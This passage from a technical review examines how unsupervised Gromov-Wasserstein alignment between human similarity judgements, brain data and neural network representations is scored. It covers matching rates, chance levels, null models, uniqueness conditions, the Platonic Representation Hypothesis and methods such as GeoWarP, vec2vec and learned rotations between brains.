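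The matching rate is also poor at distinguishing structures that are far apart. Takeda and colleagues point out that it cannot fall further once it reaches chance, whereas the correlation can. LGd and CA1 have similarly low matching rates, although one has a correlation of 0.4 and the other of about zero. When the researchers grouped brain areas by correlation, VISrl, VISp and LGd lay progressively farther from the higher visual areas, in line with the known order of processing, but when they used the matching rate, each of the three stood alone. Two structures that both match at 100% can also differ in how closely their distances agree.

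The matching rate also depends on how densely the items fill the space. For example, suppose colours lie on a regular three-dimensional grid, and noise shifts each colour's apparent position along every axis with a standard deviation of half the grid spacing. Matching each shifted colour to the nearest grid point picks the right colour 32% of the time. With eight times as many colours in the same space, the spacing halves and the rate falls to 6%, although people's perception and the noise have not changed.

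Dividing by the chance level does not remove this dependence. If the first grid has 93 colours and the second 744, the rates are 30 and 42 times chance, so the larger set now scores higher. Two studies with different items can be compared only by aligning subsets of the same size and similar spacing.

The same caution applies to Takeda and colleagues' results for mice and people. For the human analysis, they used brain scans of eight people who each saw the same 515 colour photographs three times. They aligned two groups of four people, again repeating this for ten random splits. The alignment matched 21% of the photographs in the human primary visual cortex, V1, compared with 93.6% in its mouse counterpart. The researchers attribute the lower human rates to the scanner, which records brain activity less directly than electrodes do, and to averaging over 4 people instead of 16 mice. The number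 of photographs is probably a third reason, because with 515 photographs instead of 118, each one has more similar photographs it could be mismatched with. Aligning random subsets of 118 of the 515 photographs would show how much the number matters.

### Noise in the human data

Noise lowers the matching rate even when two groups have identical underlying structures. A baseline comparison between two groups of people shows how large this effect is. Takeda and colleagues could not obtain statistically reliable alignments between single animals or single people, so all their results concern groups.

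*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) uses such a baseline in another field. To compare models with people's probability judgements, the researchers split their participants in half, compared the halves, and used the result as both a baseline for the models and a noise ceiling, the best score that the noise in the data allows.

Each half of a data set is noisier than the whole, so a split-half score underestimates the ceiling for a model compared with all the data. When the score is a correlation, a standard formula can correct for this. The two halves of the emotion data correlated at 0.86, so, assuming independent errors, two data sets of the original size would correlate at about 0.92.

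Matching rates have no comparable formula, because structures with the same correlation can have very different rates. Researchers can instead align groups of increasing size and see whether the matching rate levels off. If it is still rising at the largest size, the rate reflects the amount of data as well as the structure. A simpler remedy is to align the model with each half separately, as with the colour ratings.

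### What counts as a match

Asanuma and colleagues could count any non-zero diagonal weight as a match because each row of their plans had just one non-zero weight.

Counting non-zero diagonal entries would fail for most of the other studies. Sinkhorn scaling leaves some weight in every cell, apart from rounding, so any plan would have a matching rate of 100%.

Ties can cause a similar problem. Asanuma and colleagues' formula counts an item as matched whenever its diagonal weight equals the largest in the row, even if other weights are just as large, but the arg max function in most software returns only the first of several equal weights. A uniform plan, which contains no information about the matching, would score 100% under the formula and 1/*n* with arg max.

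The direction of the comparison matters too when plans are spread out. The following plan gives the share of each item's weight that goes to each partner:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| **B** | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| **C** | 15% | 34% | 51% |

Along the rows, A and B both go to a, and C goes to c, so two of the three items match. Down the columns, a comes from B, b from A and c from C, so only one matches. The matching rate is therefore 67% from the person to the model but 33% from the model to the person. Both rates would be easy to report, and a large gap between them would be a sign that several items have the same best match.

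### Chance levels for one plan and for the best of many

A random one-to-one matching has one correct match on average, and the spread around this average hardly depends on the number of items, except in very small collections. The probability is 37% for no correct matches, 37% for one, 18% for two, 6% for three and 2% for four or more. A single random matching is therefore unlikely to have four or more correct matches, whether there are 118 items or 1,854.

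By this standard, LGd did slightly better than chance. A rate of 2.8% means 3.3 correctly matched photographs per split, or about 33 over the ten splits, while random matchings would give about 10. Ten independent random matchings would almost never produce 33 correct matches. The splits are not independent because they reuse the same 32 mice, but the result still suggests a weak common structure in LGd. Takeda and colleagues, however, describe the rate as nearly equivalent to chance.

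Selecting the best of many plans raises the chance level, which is about five hits (0.28%) for the 500 runs in the object study. Takahashi and colleagues simulated this selection but still described the best self-supervised network's 27 hits (1.46%) as chance. This may be because their chart includes rates of over 20%, which makes the simulated range too narrow to see and puts both 0.28% and 1.46% close to zero.

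The emotion study's shuffled control shows the same pattern in larger sets of clips. This control may also come from the run with the most hits. The last column gives the average for the best of the same number of random matchings.

| Clips | Random starts | Hits with shuffled ratings | Hits for the best random matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 10,000 | about 6 | 6.7 |
| 750 | 1,000 | 5 | 5.5 |
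| 2,184 | 200 | 5 | 4.6 |

A plan chosen without labels should have about one hit in every row, but the counts fit the last column much better. If the control scores come from such a selection, the published level of about 1.1% for 550 clips is roughly six times too strict, and 1/*n* (0.18%) would be the fairer comparison.

### Why random matchings are a weak null

A null distribution gives the scores to expect if there is no real correspondence. Random matchings scatter every item independently, but the search keeps similar items together, so whole groups tend to go to the right place or the wrong place at once.

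A ring of twelve equally spaced hues shows the difference. The distances fit 24 matchings equally well, including the correct one. These matchings average exactly one hit, the same as random matchings. But one of the 24 matches all twelve hues correctly, so a search that is equally likely to end at any of them has a 4% chance of a perfect score, compared with one in 479 million for a random matching. A test against random matchings would therefore make a perfect score look like overwhelming evidence that the distances identify each hue, even though they cannot distinguish the correct matching from the other 23.

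Category structure inflates scores in a less extreme way. If a plan sends some of the animals to animals, a few of them will reach the right animal by luck. Shuffling the labels only within each category gives a stricter null, because it leaves the category matching unchanged. For a one-to-one plan, the expected number of hits under this null is

$$
\sum_c \frac{m_c}{n_c},
$$

where *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of items in category *c* and *m*<sub>c</sub> is the number of them that the plan sends to an item of the same category.

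If all ten clusters had similar category matching rates, this formula would give about five hits for Gemini and seven for the two human groups on the emotion clips. The actual counts were 13 and 90.

The self-supervised network had 27 hits. Its category matching rate of at most about 25% over 20 categories would give only around five hits, so the network seems to share some structure with people that is finer than the categories. But it need not distinguish individual objects, since correctly matching 27 groups of about 69 objects and pairing the objects at random within each group would also give 27 hits on average. A within-category shuffle controls only for the categories that the researcher has defined, so smaller groups, such as birds among the animals, can still raise the score.

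### Choosing a plan with the labels

Takahashi and colleagues report the plan with the highest matching rate alongside the one with the lowest GWD. They argue that the matching rate is so discontinuous that, with only 500 runs, the lowest-GWD plan may be unrepresentative by chance. This concern is fair because two plans with nearly the same GWD can differ by hundreds of matched objects. But a researcher who did not know the labels could not have picked out the plan with the highest matching rate, so that rate does not measure how well unsupervised alignment works.

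Comparing the result with the best of 500 random matchings corrects for the number of attempts, but not for the kind of plans the search produces. On the ring of twelve hues, 200 runs would almost certainly include at least one perfect matching, while the best of 200 random matchings would have a matching rate of about 39%. The selected plan would therefore score far above the random matchings, even though the distances contain no information about which hue is which.

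Untrained networks that have gone through the same search make a better control. Takahashi and colleagues aligned untrained networks of three architectures, with ten random sets of starting weights for each, which shows what the search and selection produce without any training. These results don't measure chance alone, because even an untrained network gives similar vectors to images that share simple features, and people may find some of those images similar too. The comparison between kinds of training also remains largely valid despite the selection, because every network had 500 runs and the same advantage from the labels. The self-supervised networks still stayed far below most of the others.

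Researchers could reduce the bias by using half the labels to choose a plan and the other half to score it. Chance matches in the first half would then not raise the reported rate. The score would measure something slightly different, namely how well the remaining items match once some correspondences are known. On the ring of hues, half the labels would be enough to pick the right rotation, and the other half would then score 100%.

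### Top-k and category rates

Accepting the *k* largest weights in each row gives credit for near misses. This works only if the plan is spread out, because each row of a one-to-one plan has a single non-zero weight and the remaining top-*k* places go to arbitrary items. Takeda and colleagues therefore suggest using a larger ε when calculating top-*k* rates. Researchers should then use the same ε for every comparison. They usually select ε separately for each pair of structures, so one model may have a higher top-5 rate than another partly because its plan is more spread out.

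A category matching rate has its own chance level, which is the sum of the squares of the categories' shares of the items. The 515 photographs in the human brain study had 80 categories. If these were equally large, the chance level would be 1.25%, but it was actually 18.7%. Many photographs showed several kinds of object, and for each of these Takeda and colleagues kept only the label that was most common in the whole set, which made the large categories larger. A single category containing 43% of the photographs would contribute 18.5% to the chance level.

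The category matching rate also counts exact matches, so it can be high without any agreement about categories. The last column below therefore covers only the wrongly matched photographs and gives the share that still went to the right category, calculated from the published averages.

| Brain region | Matching rate | Category matching rate | Right category among the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (early visual) | 21% | 37% | 20% |
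| V2 (early visual) | 20% | 38% | 23% |
| V3 (early visual) | 7.2% | 29% | 23% |
| pVTC (ventral temporal) | 11% | 41% | 34% |
| aVTC (ventral temporal) | 11% | 42% | 35% |
| OPA (place-selective) | 4.8% | 30% | 26% |
| PPA (place-selective) | 6.2% | 34% | 30% |
| RSC (place-selective) | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
| MTL (non-visual) | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance | 0.2% | 18.7% | 18.5% |

V1 and the ventral temporal cortex have similar category matching rates, but their errors differ. When V1's transport plan matches a picture to the wrong one, the two share a category barely more often than chance, so V1 seems to identify particular pictures without grouping them by what they show. In the ventral temporal cortex, about a third of the wrong matches are in the right category. Takeda and colleagues saw the same tendency in the transport plans, where a dining table might be matched to a chair.

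The correction also narrows the gap between the human-human and human-Gemini comparisons, from 16 percentage points in category matching rate to 11. Among wrongly matched clips, 60% stayed in the right cluster when the two human groups were matched to each other, and 49% when people were matched to Gemini.

For comparisons between different human brain regions, the correlation was more informative than either rate because it clearly separated V1, V2 and V3 from the higher visual regions. The matching rates were only slightly above chance and showed no clear pattern, and the category rates showed only a faint one. When data are this noisy, a correlation over thousands of distances can detect a similarity that exact item-by-item matching misses.

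### The Gromov-Wasserstein distance as a score

The GWD itself needs no labels and changes smoothly as the distances change. However, it does not indicate whether the matches are correct, as the half-turn of the hues shows. It can rank models only if they were all normalised the same way and their transport plans have a similar spread.

Most studies also lack a formal test of whether a GWD is larger than sampling error would produce. *Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenter Surrogates* (2026) develops one for a simpler quantity, the lower bound that compares the sorted distances of each structure. Calculating this bound requires no search for a transport plan, so local minima are not a problem. The paper derives how the statistic varies when each object is represented by randomly drawn points. This gives a test of whether several objects differ in more than position and orientation, and a way to classify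 objects with controlled error rates. The paper applies both to the shapes of protein domains.

For similarity judgements, the test would answer a narrower question than the alignment does, because it uses only the collection of distances and ignores which items they connect. The ring with a displaced yellow and the ring with a displaced blue contain the same distances, so the test could not tell them apart, though they do have the same shape. The test would also be useless after histogram matching, which makes the two collections of distances identical.

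### How far the matches are from the truth

A more graded score measures how far each item's assigned partner lies from its true one. With the human dissimilarity matrix D and both sets of items in the same order, it can take the form

$$
1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}D_{ij}}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}} .
$$

The score is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the average distance between the true and assigned partners, and the denominator is the same average under a uniform plan. A perfect matching scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. If the uniform plan's average is 0.5, an item assigned to a near-identical shade at distance 0.05 from its true partner contributes 0.9 instead of counting as a failure.

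This score also distinguishes between shifted mappings that all have a matching rate of 0%. On a regular ring of six hues, moving every hue one step gives a score of 0.33, and sending every hue to its opposite gives −1. A strongly negative score is a sign of a consistent reversal, which the matching rate does not distinguish from noise. The score depends on which items are included, because adding many distant ones raises the average distance, so the same errors lower the score less.

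### Agreement between plans

Repeating the alignment can show whether the wrong matches are meaningful. For each item, a researcher can calculate how often two low-GWD runs assign it the same partner. This calculation needs no labels, so it also works where no correct pairing exists. High agreement does not prove that the matching is correct, because the same average distances guide all runs that start near the uniform plan, and those runs can make the same mistake.

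Comparing plans from different groups of people or animals is a stronger check. Takeda and colleagues' ten splits would allow this comparison for LGd. If a photograph were matched to a different partner in every split, the likely cause would be noise or a failed search. If it were repeatedly matched to the same wrong partner, the mapping would be consistently shifted. Because the splits share animals, some agreement would come from the overlap alone, so new animals would give a cleaner test.

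A further control would test whether a low matching rate adds information beyond the correlation. The researcher copies one structure, adds random errors until the copy correlates with the original as strongly as the second structure does, and aligns the copy with the original. For LGd, that correlation is 0.4. If the copy also matched only about 3% of the photographs, random noise would be enough to explain the result. If it matched most of them, the two pseudo-mice would differ in some more systematic way. The errors should be added to the neural responses rather than to each distance separately, because an error in the response to one photograph changes all of that photograph's distances together. Independent errors in its 117 distances would largely cancel out and make the copy too easy to align.

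## Whether internal distances are enough to recover the correspondence

A search can find the right matching only if the distances determine it uniquely. In the three-item example, they did not do this for the tied items. In November 2026, Syrota and colleagues worked out when two models of the same data have exactly one alignment that preserves distances. Their theory concerns neural networks, but it also shows what a comparison with people must assume.

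### Conditions for a unique correspondence

The theory has four conditions:

1. The data lie near a smooth surface that is in one piece, has a limited extent and contains data everywhere. Photographs of a face that turns and changes expression, for example, differ in only a few ways, so they fill a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. If the sheet had two separate pieces, no path along it would join them, and items on different pieces would have no finite distance between them.
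2. Each model supplies coordinates for this surface. Different data points get different vectors, and neighbouring points get neighbouring vectors. If a model gives two shades the same vector, its distances cannot separate them.
3. Both models assign the same distance to every pair of data points. Otherwise the true correspondence distorts some distances, and a wrong one may distort them less.
4. The data have no symmetry, so only leaving every point in place preserves both the distances and how common each kind of data point is. Any symmetry would give a second matching that fits exactly as well as the true one.

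When all four hold, the Gromov-Wasserstein problem has a single best plan, which is the true correspondence.

Equal distances are hard to obtain with the usual measures. A network can stretch one region of its vector space and shrink another without losing any information, and this changes the Euclidean distances. Syrota and colleagues therefore measure how much the decoded image changes along the way from one vector to the other. They tested this on pairs of small image generators trained on the same pictures under different assumptions about how the vectors should spread out. On handwritten digits, the two generators' distances correlated above 0.97 with the new measure and at 0.71 with the Euclidean one. When the researchers aligned the generators using the same images on both sides and the new distances, at least 99% of new test digits were matched to their counterparts, compared with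 35% for a Gromov-Wasserstein plan based on Euclidean distances.

This remedy does not apply directly to people, because they supply distances but no decoder. Researchers can change how they measure distance in the model, but they are still trying to find out whether any such measure agrees with human judgements. The theory therefore cannot guarantee the third condition in these comparisons, and researchers have to test it.

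Symmetry is a smaller problem in theory than in practice. Points spread evenly over a sphere look the same after any rotation. If the points are denser around one spot, only rotations about the axis through that spot and some reflections remain. A second, smaller concentration off the axis leaves a single reflection, and a third removes it. Syrota and colleagues prove that having no symmetry is typical, because an arbitrarily small change in the density of the data can remove every symmetry.

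A near-symmetry can still lead the search to a wrong match. Photographs of faces look almost equally natural after a left-right flip, and in 7 of 35 attempts to align generators of faces, the researchers' method matched most faces to their mirror images. Gromov-Wasserstein alone failed in ten. The researchers' method started with the linear problem, which compares each item's list of distances, then gradually shifted the weight to the Gromov-Wasserstein objective. The linear problem alone has a unique answer only under a stricter condition, that almost every item has its own distribution of distances, but the combined method has the true correspondence as its only optimum even without that condition.

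Training can also create symmetry. Contrastive methods push a network's vectors towards an even spread over a sphere, which may partly explain why the SimCLR networks were so hard to match with people. It cannot be the whole reason, because some CLIP models, which are also trained contrastively, did much better.

### When both sides contain the same items

People and models usually judge the same items, which makes the problem easier. Syrota and colleagues prove that if two models encode the same randomly drawn items and their distances agree exactly, the best plan recovers every match, even when the underlying data are symmetric. For example, if points are drawn uniformly from a sphere, two pairs are almost never the same distance apart, so the sample breaks the symmetry. If the models encode independent samples instead, the best plan only approaches the true correspondence as the samples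 grow, and the proof gives no rate of convergence.

Two of these assumptions often fail in similarity studies. Researchers choose items deliberately, and an evenly spaced set such as the ring of twelve hues has the symmetry that random sampling would have broken. Human distances also never match a model's exactly.

The triangle inequality gives a simple limit on how much disagreement is safe. Let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the two matrices, and let *s* be the smallest root-mean-square change that any relabelling makes to one of them. A wrong one-to-one matching then has a root-mean-square mismatch of at least *s* − δ, while the true one has δ. The true matching is certain to win if

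$$
\delta<\frac{s}{2}.
$$

For the ring of six hues with a displaced yellow, *s* is 0.067, so differences of up to 0.033 are safe on a scale from 0 to 1. For 93 colours that include two shades whose distances to the others differ by 0.05, *s* is at most 0.010 and the limit falls to 0.005. Averaged ratings are rarely that precise, but the limit is for the worst possible pattern of errors. Random errors mostly cancel, so a matching can still be correct when they are much larger.

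Although crowding more items into the same space causes more confusions, adding items can also make the matching easier. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, a preprint of a 2020 paper, examined this with concepts whose vectors came from text, labelled images and sound recordings. They wanted to know whether a child could in principle learn what words refer to without anyone pointing at the objects. For each number of correct matches, they sampled up to 10,000 mappings between the text and image concepts and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two similarity matrices. They then tested how closely this correlation followed the share of correct matches:

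| Concepts | Correlation between a mapping's fit and its accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Adding concepts gives each one more relations to the others. But even with a value of 0.98, the best-fitting mapping may not be the correct one. Roads and Love found "misleading mappings", which fit better than the correct mapping. They sampled mappings instead of searching for the best one. Swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as pear and apple, lowered the fit by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts of different kinds, such as pear and violin. New items therefore help most when they are close to some existing items and far from others.

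Adding sound as a third source of distances also helped. With ten concepts, about half of the sampled wrong mappings were misleading when only text and images were used, compared with 39% when sound was added. Kawakita and colleagues' proposal to have people compare colours with musical tones relies on the same principle.

### The convergence hypothesis

These results don't explain why two systems with different training should have similar distances. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. On this view, images and sentences both come from the same world, much as the shadows in Plato's cave are cast by real objects, so a network that models either one well enough should recover the same underlying structure.

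Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best of them, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also derive convergence for an idealised world made of separate events, in which every image or sentence identifies exactly one event. Certain contrastive learners then give events *a* and *b* the similarity

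$$
K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}
$$

up to a constant, where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together. The formula contains nothing about how the learner observed the events, so a vision model and a language model would arrive at the same similarities. As an example, Huh and colleagues derived colour similarities from how often colours occur together in images, and compared them with similarities from language models. Both roughly reproduced the arrangement of colours in human perception, which may help to explain GPT-4's success with hex codes.

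In practice, image models and text models do not receive the same information, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and no picture shows exactly what "I believe in the freedom of speech" means.

The main evidence for convergence uses a nearest-neighbour score, which is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more neighbours in common with each other. Language models that predicted text better also had more neighbours in common with vision models on captioned Wikipedia pictures, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

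In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) present strong evidence that much of it is real. They kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Scores for pairs of models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew, so size alone does not explain the fall.

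In a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include any picture with a vehicle. In a large one, the nearest neighbours in a vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement hardly changed with the size of the collection. Image and text representations therefore share broad categories but differ in how items are arranged within them. This difference remained with newer, stronger language models and with richer captions.

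According to Koepke and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some global measures of agreement rise with network size even without real similarity. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence for global convergence but left the agreement between neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues reply that neighbourhoods among about 1,000 items are coarse, so the surviving agreement also concerns broad categories.

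If this is right, matching without labels should often succeed for categories and fail for single items when the two systems learned from different kinds of data. People and Gemini showed this pattern on the emotion clips.

### Matching images to text

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested this by matching categories. For each category, they averaged a vision model's vectors over the category's images and a language model's vectors over several phrases for it. They then looked for the one-to-one matching with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein distance. With ten categories, a computer can check all 3.6 million matchings. The best vision model, DINOv2, which was trained only on images, reached 80% accuracy on one set of images and 100% on another.

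The same experiment gives rare direct evidence that the search can fail even when the distances determine the correct matching. For one pair of models, the matching with the lowest objective value was entirely correct, but entropic Gromov-Wasserstein, a standard solver, never found it in the researchers' runs. It matched 33.5% of the classes correctly on average, with an objective value about four times the minimum. Many random starts would probably have helped with so few classes.

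Schnaus and colleagues used a solver that also computes a lower bound on the cost, so they could prove that their matching was the best for up to 40 classes. At 100 classes, a large gap remained between the matching's cost and that bound. They also used the true pairing to select classes on which the two models agreed well, so the good results for larger sets come from favourable cases. In one of the collections, DINOv2's accuracy fell faster than CLIP's as the number of classes grew. This resembles the difference between self-supervised networks and CLIP on the THINGS objects.

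A year later, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, moved from class averages to individual images and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, has three stages:

1. Draw 10,000 vectors from each side, group each set into 30 clusters and match the cluster centres. Repeat this 30 times and average the results.
2. Use the averaged result to give each image a provisional caption, and find the rotation that best carries the image vectors onto their captions.
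3. Match the rotated vectors again, recalculate the rotation, and repeat both steps 100 times.

The first stage maximises centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard score for comparing two tables of similarities after subtracting their averages. Let K and K′ hold the inner products between the C cluster centres on each side, and let *k*<sub>i</sub> and *k*′<sub>j</sub> be their row sums. The matching σ with the highest CKA is the one that maximises

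$$
\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,K'_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}-\frac{2}{C}\sum_i k_i\,k'_{\sigma(i)} .
$$

A one-to-one Gromov-Wasserstein matching of the two similarity tables maximises the first sum. The second sum depends only on each cluster's total similarity to all the others. GeoWarP centres the vectors beforehand, which makes these totals small, so the two problems are nearly the same. For individual vectors of length 1, the inner product is 1 minus the cosine distance, so using similarities instead of cosine distances does not change the Gromov-Wasserstein problem.

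Centring also removes the only information that Gromov-Wasserstein can use when it starts from a uniform plan. In a test with one pair of models, starting from a uniform or random plan gave a much worse initial alignment than matching clusters did.

GeoWarP matches the clusters with MPOpt, a combinatorial solver that repeatedly merges and improves candidate matchings. On the 2025 class-matching problems, MPOpt found the proven best matching for 40 classes in 108 seconds, while the earlier solver took 389. For 100 classes, MPOpt took almost four hours, and nobody knows whether the matching it found is the best.

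Schnaus and colleagues measured accuracy by the share of candidates that lie closer to an item than its true partner. This share is 0 for a perfect alignment and 0.5 for a random one. It averaged 0.154 over 21 pairs of vision and language models, so about 154 of 1,000 captions would rank ahead of the right one. A CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images scored 0.0006. GeoWarP therefore finds the right kind of scene far more often than the right caption. When the images and captions came from different collections and had no true pairs, the score was 0.236.

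The alignment worked better for pairs of models with a higher CKA. But calculating CKA requires knowing the true pairing of items, and the researchers know of no reliable way to tell from unlabelled data whether two structures are similar enough to align. A few known item pairs help greatly. With up to 20 of them, GeoWarP's error was at least 14 times smaller than that of the best competing method.

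GeoWarP's competitors included vec2vec, which Jha, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). It trains a network to translate vectors from one model into vectors that a second network cannot distinguish from the other model's own. Other training terms preserve the similarities between items and ensure that translating a vector there and back returns the original. Although vec2vec was developed for text models, it was unstable even on those in Schnaus and colleagues' tests, with an average error of 0.41, and it was close to chance between images and text. A simpler successor, mini-vec2vec, matches clusters and then fits a rotation. It reduced the error on the text models to 0.0003.

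### Aligning individual brains

Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied mini-vec2vec to scans of the same eight people that Takeda and colleagues had studied. They first trained a separate encoder for each person on thousands of pictures that only that person had seen. Each picture appeared up to three times, and the encoder learned to produce similar vectors for repeated viewings. They then learned rotations between people from these unshared pictures and tested them on the 515 shared photographs, the same ones Takeda and colleagues had used.

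| Method | Images used to align two people | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein, simply compressed scans | The 515 test images, without labels | 1.1% |
| Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein, encoder vectors | The 515 test images, without labels | 46.5% |
| Learned rotation for each pair of people | Unshared images | 78.0% |
| Learned rotations into one common space | Unshared images | 82% |
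| Supervised maps, encoder vectors | Up to 485 other shared images, with labels | 77.2–88.6% |
| Chance | | 0.2% |

The encoder made the largest difference. With the same alignment method, it raised the number of correctly matched images from about 6 to 239 out of 515, and the correlation between people's dissimilarity matrices rose from 0.39 to 0.64. Takeda and colleagues had matched at most 21% of these photographs, even between groups of people. Better use of repeated measurements may therefore improve matching more than a better search would.

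Gromov-Wasserstein used only the 515 test images, whereas the rotations were fitted to thousands of other images, so the gap between 46.5% and 78% does not show that rotations are the better method in general. Fitting the rotations to the same 515 images would make the comparison fair. All eight encoders also had the same design and training objective, which may have contributed to their shared geometry.

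Marcos-Manchón and colleagues chose among ten candidate rotations for each pair of people without using labels. They preferred rotations that were consistent across people, meaning that mapping the first person to the second and then to the third gave nearly the same result as mapping the first directly to the third. Studies that align several groups with a model could select transport plans in the same way, instead of relying only on the lowest GWD.

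They also used known pairs to fit maps from four neural networks to each person's brain vectors. Maps restricted to a rotation, with an allowance for different numbers of dimensions, ranked the right image first for at most 29% of the photographs, and more flexible linear maps reached 51%. Rotations between people reached 82%, even though they were learned without pairs. The brains' geometries were thus much more similar to each other than to those of the networks' final layers, so a rotation learned without pairs would be unlikely to match these layers to brains nearly as well.

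### Which methods suit human judgements

| Method | What it needs | Size at which it worked | Tried on human similarity judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov-Wasserstein | Two distance matrices | 85 of 93 colours; up to 26% of 1,854 objects | Yes |
| Comparing sampled concept mappings | Two or more similarity matrices | Up to 300 concepts, without a search for the best mapping | No |
| Quadratic assignment | Two distance matrices with equally many items | 40 classes with a proven optimum | No |
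| GeoWarP | Many vectors from each system | Tens of thousands of images and captions, coarsely | No, but on brain scans |
| vec2vec | Many vectors from each system | Some pairs of text models | No |
| Learned rotations between brains | Repeated scans of thousands of images per person | 515 test images | No, only brain scans |

The methods that learn a rotation or translation need coordinates, while a similarity experiment produces a table of distances. Researchers can fit coordinates to the table, as the colour and object studies did. The main obstacle is then the number of items. With thirty clusters, each would hold about three of the 93 colours, but about 62 of the THINGS objects. One could match the human and network clusters of THINGS objects with a combinatorial solver, then start the Gromov-Wasserstein updates from that result. If many objects in the self-supervised networks then matched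 their human counterparts at a lower GWD than before, the earlier searches had missed a correspondence that the distances were enough to recover.
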